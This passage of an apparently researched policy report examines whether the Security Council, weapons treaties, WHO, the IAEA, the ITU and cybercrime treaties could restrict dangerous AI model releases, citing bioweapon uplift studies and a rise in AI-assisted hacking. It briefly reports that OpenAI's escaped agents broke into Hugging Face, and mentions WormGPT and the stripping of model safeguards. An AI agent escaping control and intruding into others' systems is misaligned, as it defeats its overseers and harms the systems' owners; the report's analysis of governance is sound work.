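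If the American government refused to enforce an order against one of its own companies, the Council's main remedy would be further measures, which the United States could also veto. A government willing to act against its own companies does not need the Council. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for 18 days on American orders.

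The Council's speed is also a problem. It took seventeen days to pass Resolution 1373, even after a catastrophe that nobody disputed. Resolution 1540 took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote. If the Council started work when a developer announced an open-weight release, it would probably finish long after people had downloaded the model.

### Should fifteen states make law for everyone?

Some governments argue that the Council should not make general rules. They say the Charter gave it emergency powers to deal with particular crises, and that states normally make general law by negotiating treaties that each can refuse to join. The private talks on Resolution 1540 caused "some consternation" among other UN members, according to SIPRI, and the Council held an open meeting on April 22, 2004 so that they could comment. Pakistan, then an elected member, questioned whether the Council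 should legislate for the world but voted for the resolution six days later.

Defenders of the resolution reply that every UN member accepted the Council's decisions in advance under Article 25, and that Articles 39 and 41 do not limit a threat to one country or one crisis. The existing treaties on these weapons mainly covered the actions of states, and a new treaty on private groups would have taken years and bound only the states that joined. Chatham House also notes that the Council could act faster than treaty-makers usually do.

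This reply is fairly convincing for Resolution 1540, but less so for a general system of AI licensing. Treaties had already banned chemical and biological weapons when the Council required states, in 2004, to enforce similar bans against private actors. No worldwide treaty forbids the release of a dangerous model, so the Council would be creating a new rule if it required licensing, and the 178 UN members without a seat would have good reason to object. A resolution that required states to put models on their control lists if tests show that they give real help with biological weapons would be much closer to Resolution 1540. It would still fail if the United States or China voted against it.

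## Bodies for biological, chemical and nuclear hazards

The Security Council would have to agree on a new rule before it could restrict an AI model. Four permanent regimes already cover the weapons and outbreaks that a model could help someone cause. States built all four around physical dangers such as pathogens, toxic chemicals and uranium, so it is often unclear how far their rules reach software. Under the five questions, they compare as follows:

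| Regime | Subject | Strongest power | Whom it binds | United States and China | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Agents and toxins with no peaceful justification | A ban, with complaints to the Security Council | States | Both are parties | When a state appears to have broken its duties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals meant for prohibited purposes | A ban, with inspections | States, which must bind companies by law | Both are parties | Routinely at declared sites, elsewhere on suspicion |
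| World Health Organization | Health, especially the spread of disease | Regulations that members can reject | States | China is a member; the United States left in January 2026 | Mostly once a health threat has appeared |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear material and facilities | Inspections | States with safeguards agreements | Both are members, with inspections only at sites they offer | Continuously, for material under safeguards |

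### How much models help with biology

A body that wants to act on a dangerous model needs evidence that the model would help someone cause harm. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) poses 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, which scientists usually learn to solve through hands-on work. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties, got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts.

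Other studies measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than without one. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had a version of the model without its usual safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need stricter protections, so it released the model with those protections.

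*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

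Results from laboratories are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

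These studies give good evidence that models help people plan and troubleshoot, but not yet that they help novices make a virus. The laboratory result is also a poor guide to current models, because the trial used models that were over a year old by December 2026, and newer ones are far more capable.

Specialised models can also design biological sequences directly. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using such models to design about 300 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), in August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, cited reports of AI-designed viruses as a sign of new security challenges.

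### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Convention took effect in 1975. It has 189 parties and none has ever withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same promise covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous virus, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The ban also covers viruses that nobody had imagined in 1972, including one designed by an AI model. The model itself is neither an agent nor a toxin, and a general-purpose model is not equipment designed to use one. A government that trained a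 model to create a biological weapon would break Article I by developing the weapon, and the model would be evidence of the violation.

Article III forbids states to transfer these items "to any recipient whatsoever" or to "assist, encourage, or induce any State, group of States or international organizations" to acquire them. The UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention* page replaces that list with "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording. Read literally, the ban on assistance doesn't cover helping a terrorist cell or a student working alone. The parties have narrowed this gap by declaring at several review conferences that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and subnational levels.

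The Biological Weapons Convention applies to companies indirectly, through Article IV, which requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons on its territory. Governments choose the measures, and most have made it a crime to produce such weapons. A government could also decide that testing AI models is necessary, though Article IV does not mention research tools or information.

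A state that believes another has broken the Biological Weapons Convention may complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia became the first to do so in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its draft resolution calling for an investigation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A complaint that the United States had failed to control an AI developer would also go to the Council, where an American veto could block any investigation.

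The Convention has no organisation that could examine the evidence first. Negotiators spent the 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022, the parties set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance, national implementation, and scientific developments. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no state has to honour its agreement on any paragraph until every state accepts the whole document, so the talks could still fail. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Delegates were also still divided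 over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Their report would go to the 2027 review conference. Meyer has warned that anything that conference only begins to discuss might have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

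The draft includes a mechanism for scientific advice, which would be the natural place to send a study showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen. Its experts could assess the study and report to the parties, but they could not restrict the model. Until the mechanism exists, a government could raise the matter at an annual meeting or ask for consultations under Article V. A review conference would help most by declaring that Article IV requires governments to test high-risk models before release. The declaration would guide how courts read the article without amending the treaty.

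Experts at a panel organised by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), suggested less demanding steps. One wanted governments to encourage their AI companies to adopt codes of conduct for training and releasing biological models. Another, Geoffrey Otim, proposed a common framework of safety filters, audits and tiers of access. Governments would have to apply both ideas. Even voluntary guidance can be contentious. In August, the United States tried to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists, from the working group's draft.

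### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The OPCW has its own inspectors, and there is no equivalent international organisation for biological weapons.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the Convention, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ordinary ingredient in some inks and dyes, but it counts as a chemical weapon if the person holding it intends to make mustard gas. The definition also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and equipment designed for use with those munitions. It does not cover an AI model,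 even one that can provide detailed information about nerve agents.

The definition works well for chemicals that a model invents, because a substance does not have to be listed to meet it. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group, describes a 2022 study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. If anyone made one of those molecules to poison people, the Convention would already cover it.

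Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states, and to pass criminal laws against it. Legal persons include companies, so this obligation is more explicit than the equivalent one in the Biological Weapons Convention. However, jurisdiction over companies remains with national courts, and the OPCW cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product.

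Under Article IX, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. No state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. States can still request one, and in July 2025 the OPCW listed a report on its staff's readiness to carry one out as part of the Council's business (OPCW, 2025).

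In principle, inspectors could therefore visit an AI company's offices. But the state requesting the inspection would have to explain what breach it suspected, and owning a model that contains weapons-related information is not a breach. The host state could also limit access to protect confidential information, including model weights, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors would have a much clearer task at a laboratory suspected of using a model to help make a nerve agent.

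The OPCW has studied AI more thoroughly than has been possible under the biological convention. Its Director-General set up the expert group in 2024, and in March 2026 the group made sixteen recommendations. Many concern the organisation's own use of AI, such as for processing states' declarations or training inspectors. On misuse, the experts recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn those companies about the risks. They also recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries.

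The report suggests that vendors could adopt stronger measures, including identity checks and tests for dangerous capabilities before a tool's release, perhaps after talking to the OPCW. None of its recommendations would let the OPCW impose these measures. This caution partly reflects the experts' view of the danger. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), one subgroup judged that making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, even with automated laboratories, which limited the immediate risk.

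If tests showed that a model gave real help with a nerve agent, the OPCW could have its scientists review the results, and it could alert its members and help them improve their laws. A finding about a virus would fall outside its remit. Toxins such as ricin fall under both the chemical and biological weapons conventions, so the OPCW could act on findings about them, which the biological convention has no staff to do.

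### Does publishing a model count as "assisting"?

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights after tests have shown that it gives novices real help with a biological or chemical weapon. The company wants scientists to use the model and has no wish to arm anyone. Someone who says that the release breaks its home state's promise not to assist weapon makers has to establish four things:

1. The model's help is real and goes beyond what people could already get.
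2. Publishing the model assists a recipient whom the treaty covers.
3. A state can assist a weapon maker without intending to.
4. The company's conduct counts as the state's own.

The evidence that AI models provide real help is much stronger for planning than for laboratory work. A new release adds less help if equally capable weights are already online.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both forbid assistance "in any way", which is broad enough to include information. A government that sent another its notes on producing anthrax would plainly be assisting it. The chemical convention forbids helping "anyone", and review conferences have interpreted the biological one almost as broadly. But a public model release has no particular recipient. It is hard to identify anyone the release has assisted until somebody uses the model to work on a weapon, and by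 then thousands of people may have the weights.

Neither treaty specifies whether assistance must be intentional. The wording suggests that it must, because "assist" stands beside "encourage" and "induce", which normally describe deliberate acts. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies "under any circumstances", which could support strict liability. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another to break international law is likewise responsible only if it knows the circumstances. The commission's commentary adds that the state must mean to help.

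A strict reading would also conflict with other parts of the treaties. In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes. If unintended help counted as a violation, a state might break Article III whenever one of its universities published a useful microbiology textbook. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a compatible argument from the law of armed conflict, that a model becomes a weapon when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it for military effects.

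A developer that has seen alarming test results knows more than a textbook author, but it knows only that some user might misuse the model, not that any particular person will. The better reading is that knowing about a general risk does not amount to assistance, although no international court has ruled on this under either treaty.

The weakest part of the argument is that it treats the company's conduct as the state's. Under the 2001 articles, a private company's conduct is attributable to a state if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Regulating a company loosely or buying its products does not meet this test. If a government laboratory published the same model, attribution would be easy to establish and the dispute would be about intent.

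A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act, which is a more promising argument. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires governments to prevent private weapon-making, whatever the developer intended. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, even though the killings were not legally attributable to Serbia. A state had to use all means reasonably available once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk. The Court limited its reasoning to genocide, but a similar standard would suit Article IV. If someone built a weapon with a model, a government that had seen credible evidence of the danger and had the legal power to demand safeguards would struggle to defend having done nothing. But the Court also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide occurs, so the same approach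 would not help anyone trying to stop a release beforehand.

National criminal law applies to the company directly but usually requires more proof of guilt. US law makes it a crime to "knowingly" help someone make a chemical weapon. A separate statute forbids distributing information on weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone, including terrorists. An AI developer would probably rely on the same reasoning.

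The form of release also affects a company's criminal liability. A company that runs a model as a service may see a user repeatedly asking how to make sarin. If it keeps answering after its staff have understood the requests, prosecutors could argue that it knowingly helped. A company that publishes the weights gives up any chance of stopping the user, but it will probably never see the requests, so it is less likely to know enough to be an accomplice.

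### The World Health Organization

WHO is concerned with disease whatever the cause, so it does not need to prove that anyone intended a weapon. Article 2 of its Constitution gives it functions such as research and advice, and three other articles determine what its assembly of member states can adopt.

Article 23 of the WHO Constitution lets the World Health Assembly make recommendations on any matter within WHO's competence. The Assembly could recommend that governments test whether AI models can help someone misuse pathogens, but governments would not have to comply.

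Article 19 of the WHO Constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but each treaty binds only the members that accept it. The Assembly first used this power in 2003 for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, under which governments restrict cigarette advertising and sales. It is a useful precedent for AI because it covers a commercial product made by private companies. The Assembly adopted the convention four years after deciding to negotiate it, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

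Regulations under Article 21 are WHO's strongest instrument because they bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. The article limits them to five subjects, and the closest to AI is "sanitary and quarantine requirements and other procedures" for preventing the international spread of disease. "Other procedures" most naturally means measures like quarantine, which deal with infected people and goods. A wider reading could include testing whether a model helps with pathogens, but it would be risky because the International Court of Justice interpreted WHO's functions narrowly in 1996. Even if the wider reading were accepted, members could still opt out.

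The International Health Regulations, the main regulations in force under Article 21, require states to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. The regulations define an event as a manifestation of disease "or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", whatever its origin. Publishing a dangerous model probably does not qualify, although the definition could be read literally to include it, because the criteria for notification concern things like unusual illness and the risk of international spread.

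WHO would have little power over a developer even in a declared emergency. Its Director-General can issue temporary recommendations on travellers, cargo and other goods, but the Regulations define these as non-binding. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but left the recommendations non-binding. The United States had rejected the amendments that July.

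In May 2025 the Assembly adopted a second treaty under Article 19, the Pandemic Agreement. Under it, members should improve laboratory safety and prepare for outbreaks, among other things. It denies WHO's staff any authority to prescribe national laws or policies, so it could not support an order to withhold a model.

The Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. This subject has divided members since Indonesia withheld H5N1 bird flu samples in 2007, and members were still negotiating the annex on September 18, 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The annex could affect AI indirectly because the planned system covers genetic sequence information as well as physical samples. If members attached conditions to using that information, developers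 of biological models might have to meet them to get training data, but the conditions would not give WHO authority over the finished model.

If WHO had a credible study of a dangerous model, it could warn health ministries and help them prepare, but it could not force the developer to share its test results.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

People who propose an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often have its inspectors in mind. Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance does not serve any military purpose.

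Article III of the IAEA's statute gives the agency the power to run safeguards, the checks that detect military use. These safeguards cover only "information made available by the Agency" or under its supervision. The IAEA can also apply safeguards to a state's other nuclear activities if the state asks. Neither provision covers a private model trained on public documents about nuclear physics.

Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with the items under safeguards. If the Board of Governors finds that a state has broken the rules, it reports the state to the Security Council. These powers are strong, but they depend on a safeguarded project or an agreement with a state, so inspectors could not use them to enter an AI developer's data centre.

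Most inspections now rest on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material" in their peaceful activities. Negotiators focused on material because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are difficult to produce. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Inspectors can weigh these materials, seal their containers and look for missing amounts, but copying an AI model's files leaves nothing missing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that critics of the analogy make the related point that AI is hard to detect.

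Article I of the same treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to "assist, encourage, or induce" a state without them to acquire any. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this ban on assistance and uses it as a model. The IAEA does not enforce the ban, which also does not mention private groups. Security Council Resolution 1540 is more relevant to them.

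The IAEA would also struggle to judge whether a model gives useful help with designing a nuclear bomb. The people best able to check the model's answers work for governments that have nuclear weapons and keep the design details secret. Sharing those details with an international team could itself help a state acquire the bomb. The agency could more easily assess whether a model helps users hide nuclear material from inspectors, since it has its own expertise in that. If it found that a model did, it could change its inspections, but it would have to ask the developer's government to deal with the model.

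Governments can control nuclear information in ways the agency cannot. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979, the US government used the Act to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

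## Bodies for hacking and attacks on networks

No international inspectors look for hacking tools, and no treaty bans them the way two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. The most relevant bodies deal with telecommunications, criminal law and the conduct of governments.

Hackers gave all these bodies a reason to act in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*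 (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

### The International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has 194 member states, including the United States and China. Under Article 1 of its Constitution, it promotes cooperation for the "improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". It allocates radio frequencies, promotes technical standards and helps developing countries build networks. It may also "make regulations", which resembles the power a regulator of AI models would need.

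Article 4 of the ITU Constitution names only two sets of binding regulations. The Radio Regulations cover frequencies and satellite orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations set general rules for traffic between countries. Both concern the use of telecommunications, which an annex defines as sending or receiving signs, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" (meaning information) by wire, radio or similar means. Downloading a model's weights or sending a request to an API fits this definition, but the model itself does not, because it is either what is sent or a program at one end of the connection.

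ITU regulations are also not directed at AI developers. Article 6 requires states to enforce them on the "operating agencies" they authorise to run international telecommunications, such as telephone companies. A developer that also owns an undersea cable might count as an operating agency, but its duties would concern the cable. States can also stay outside new rules, because under Article 54 a revision of the regulations binds only the members that consent to it. However, a state that signs a revision is deemed to have consented if it does not announce its decision within 36 months of the revision's entry into force. The United States, for example, refused to sign the 2012 revision of the telecommunication regulations.

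Most of the ITU's technical output consists of voluntary recommendations, which companies can help write as "Sector Members".

### The right to cut off traffic

The ITU Constitution recognises one power that could interrupt access to a model, and it belongs to states rather than the ITU. Under Article 34, a government may, in accordance with its national law, cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets a government suspend international service, either entirely or for certain routes or kinds of traffic, if it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General.

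A government worried about a foreign model could therefore block its API or the website that hosts its weights without breaking the ITU Constitution. The ITU could not order or forbid the block. Blocking would work better against an API than against weights already downloaded, though some users would get around the block by routing their traffic through another country.

Article 38 is a better basis for arguing that there is a duty to act. It requires states to "safeguard" telecommunication channels and installations within their jurisdiction, and an AI-assisted attack on a telephone network would threaten these. However, the duty falls on the state where the network is, and the developer may be in another country. The network's state could meet the duty by making operators improve their security. Reading the article as a duty to control software published abroad would stretch its meaning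 considerably.

### What the ITU decided in Doha

ITU members could have tried to widen this mandate at their plenipotentiary conference, the agency's highest decision-making body, which met in Doha from November 9 to 27, 2026. In *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, CEPA, a Washington think tank, expected the conference to decide whether to extend the agency's mandate to the internet, cyber issues and AI.

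ITU's members had already adopted a resolution on AI at their 2022 conference. Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, directs the agency to continue its studies, information-sharing and training "within its mandate and core competencies". It focuses on using AI to make networks more efficient and on building networks that can support AI. It does not mention testing models or controlling their release.

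Six proposals to revise the resolution reached the conference. The American one would have barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and replaced the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion post by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. Rutkowski called the other five proposals modest, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) also asked for no change to the ITU's Constitution or Convention.

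The ITU announced on November 27 that governments had reached consensus on AI (*Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*). They agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international standards and help developing countries build skills, according to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the agency's AI work. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, but only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. So the public cannot yet check how much of the American proposal survived.

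None of the announced priorities covers model releases. Security standards might change how companies connect models to networks, but they would not determine which models a company may publish. A stronger resolution would not have changed this, because resolutions direct the ITU's work and do not give it power over companies. They are not among the legal instruments listed in Article 4, which are the Constitution, the Convention and the two sets of regulations.

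A binding ITU rule on AI would need new regulations or an amendment to the founding texts. Before the Doha meeting, some members wanted to reopen negotiations on the telecommunication regulations, and others wanted to stop reviewing them. The closing announcement did not include the outcome of that dispute, CircleID reports. The ITU has ruled out "prescriptive regulatory outcomes" for its world policy forum, which can adopt only non-binding opinions (ITU, 2026).

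The ITU could lawfully have responded to the autumn attacks by publishing security advice, training officials and helping poorer countries protect their networks. Such help may be valuable, since the NCSC believes good practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The ITU could not have made any developer withdraw a model or close an account.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

Criminal law deals with the attackers more directly. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which countries outside Europe can also join. The UN General Assembly adopted a rival treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024.

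| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025, in Hanoi |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July 2004 | Not yet in force |
| Participation | About 80 parties | 72 signatures at the Hanoi ceremony |
| United States | Party | Did not sign in Hanoi |
| China | Not a party | Signed in Hanoi |
| Offence of misusing devices | Article 6 | Article 11 |

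The UN cybercrime convention is open for signature until December 31, 2026. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and signatures do not count towards the forty. The UN's convention on organised crime, which also needed forty ratifications, took almost three years to enter into force after it opened for signature in 2000.

Both treaties require governments to punish people who break into computer systems, intercept private transmissions, damage data or disrupt a system's operation. These offences apply whether or not the attacker uses AI. It is harder to say whether they cover the company that supplied the model.

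### Is a model that can hack a device made for crime?

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention makes it an offence to produce, sell, distribute or otherwise make available a device, "including a computer program", that is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the offences above. The supplier must act intentionally and without right, and must intend that someone use the device for such an offence.

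Article 11 of the UN convention is nearly identical. It also forbids "obtaining" a tool, and it adds electronic signatures to a parallel offence that covers passwords and access codes. Both articles exclude tools supplied for authorised testing or for protecting a system. Both also let a state opt out of the offence for programs entirely, but not out of the offence of selling or distributing passwords and codes. A country can therefore join either treaty without making it a crime to distribute hacking software.

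A model release fits part of the definition, because publishing weights makes them available and a court would probably treat the weights and the code that runs them as a program. The word "primarily" is much harder to satisfy. According to the Budapest Convention's official explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but worried that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use. They settled on "primarily" and expected that this alone would "usually exclude dual-use devices".

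Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2009 of the German law that implements Article 6. The complainants, including a security professional and a university lecturer, feared prosecution for using software that could test a network or attack it. The court turned down their complaints because the law covered only programs developed or modified with the aim of committing crimes, not every program suitable for crime.

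By that standard, a general-purpose model is not a device made for crime, even if it hacks very well. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, but Mythos would not qualify either, because people who repair security flaws can also use it to find them.

A model that someone has altered for criminals could well qualify. In 2023 a seller on hacking forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built on an open-weight model, for writing malware and fraudulent emails. The seller "adapted" the model within the meaning of Article 6, and the advertising would be good evidence of intent. The developer of the original model would not be liable for the alteration. Removing a model's safeguards is less clear, since some people do it for research or because they dislike refusals.

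Even if a court decided that a model was primarily a hacking tool, prosecutors would still have to prove that its developer intended it to be used for a crime. The explanatory report requires "specific (i.e. direct) intent", which a company does not have if it publishes a model for programmers knowing that some strangers will misuse it. The treaties also require states to make companies liable for offences. Under the Budapest Convention, this duty covers only offences committed for the company's benefit by its leaders, or by people under its authority whom it failed to supervise, so it does not extend to offences by strangers who download the weights.

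National law can go further than the treaties. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Model weights are data in electronic form, and the supplier does not have to want the crime to happen. A developer that predicted criminal use in its own safety report might have reason to worry. But a case is unlikely, because under their guidance British prosecutors should consider whether an article has widespread legitimate uses. Governments could pass stricter laws to deter dangerous releases, but neither cybercrime treaty requires them to.

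### What the treaties let police do

The cybercrime treaties bind states to investigate, prosecute and cooperate. Police can ask another country to preserve computer records, hand over evidence or extradite a suspect. Each party to the Budapest Convention also keeps a 24-hour contact point. The convention's committee publishes guidance on how the text applies to newer threats, such as ransomware, and could do the same for AI models. It cannot license a model, inspect a developer or order anyone to withdraw a product. The UN convention's conference of parties, which will meet once that treaty is in force, will not have these powers either.

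In the autumn attacks, these powers would have been most useful against people who used commercial models. If British police had traced an attack to an account with an American developer, they could have asked the United States to preserve its records, which might show who paid for the account and what the user requested. An attacker running an open model on a private computer leaves no such records with the developer, so police would have to trace the network traffic or seize the machine.

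People who resell access to a model may be easier to prosecute than its developer. Article 6 covers selling a password, access code or similar data that opens a computer system, if the seller intends the buyer to use it for one of the listed offences. Using a stolen API key to enter a developer's system without permission can itself be illegal access, so the seller need not know about any later attack. The case is weaker if the reseller opened the accounts lawfully and only broke the developer's terms by sharing them, because courts disagree about when breaking such terms makes access illegal.

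Police can arrest someone for selling a stolen key or a purpose-built hacking tool before it is used in an attack, because the sale itself is an offence. With a general-purpose model, they usually have no offence to investigate until someone misuses it.

The intent requirement also makes prosecution harder when nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but both treaties criminalize illegal access only when it is intentional. A prosecutor would have to find a person who meant the break-in to happen. Other national laws would have to cover carelessness in running a test.

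### The Global Mechanism on information security

The UN's newest body on hacking and network attacks, the Global Mechanism, deals with what governments do to one another. It is a permanent forum open to all UN members, and it held its first organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in July. It replaced a temporary working group, the latest of several earlier UN processes on the subject. Its full name refers to "responsible State behaviour" in the use of information and communications technology (ICT), and its work is not directed at companies.

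Its discussions build on eleven voluntary norms that a UN expert group agreed in 2015. Under one, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technology (ICT). Under another, they should "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques". This second norm is the closest of the eleven to a rule on model releases, but, like the cybercrime treaties, it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which is not malicious in itself.

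The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new norm or even a sentence in a report. In July some states objected to how the chair had appointed the leaders of its thematic groups, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Members also argued over a rule that lets governments object to the accreditation of outside experts. Some complained that it shut out useful knowledge, while others said it kept politics out of the discussions. The rule could matter a good deal for AI, because the companies that run the models hold much of the evidence about how hackers use them.

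At the July meeting, France, Japan, Brazil and other states described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and makes them possible for people with fewer resources. One of the two thematic groups, led by Australia and Egypt, covers emerging threats to critical infrastructure. But states also asked the forum not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance, which makes it less likely to consider which models companies may release.

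When the autumn attacks came, the Global Mechanism could lawfully have helped governments compare what they were seeing and, if every government agreed, recommended common precautions. A state under attack could have used the Mechanism's directory of contacts to reach officials in the country the traffic came from. The Mechanism had no power to investigate an attack, and its thematic groups were still preparing. The chair sent out guiding questions for them on November 16, eight days before the NCSC published its warning.

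According to Arete News, OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, of activity that had targeted UNCTAD's system more than 16,000 times, and UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting. The Global Mechanism could endorse mandatory reporting by consensus, but only a national law, an EU regulation or a new international obligation could require developers to report.

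## Organisations and treaties made for AI, and the hazard of losing control

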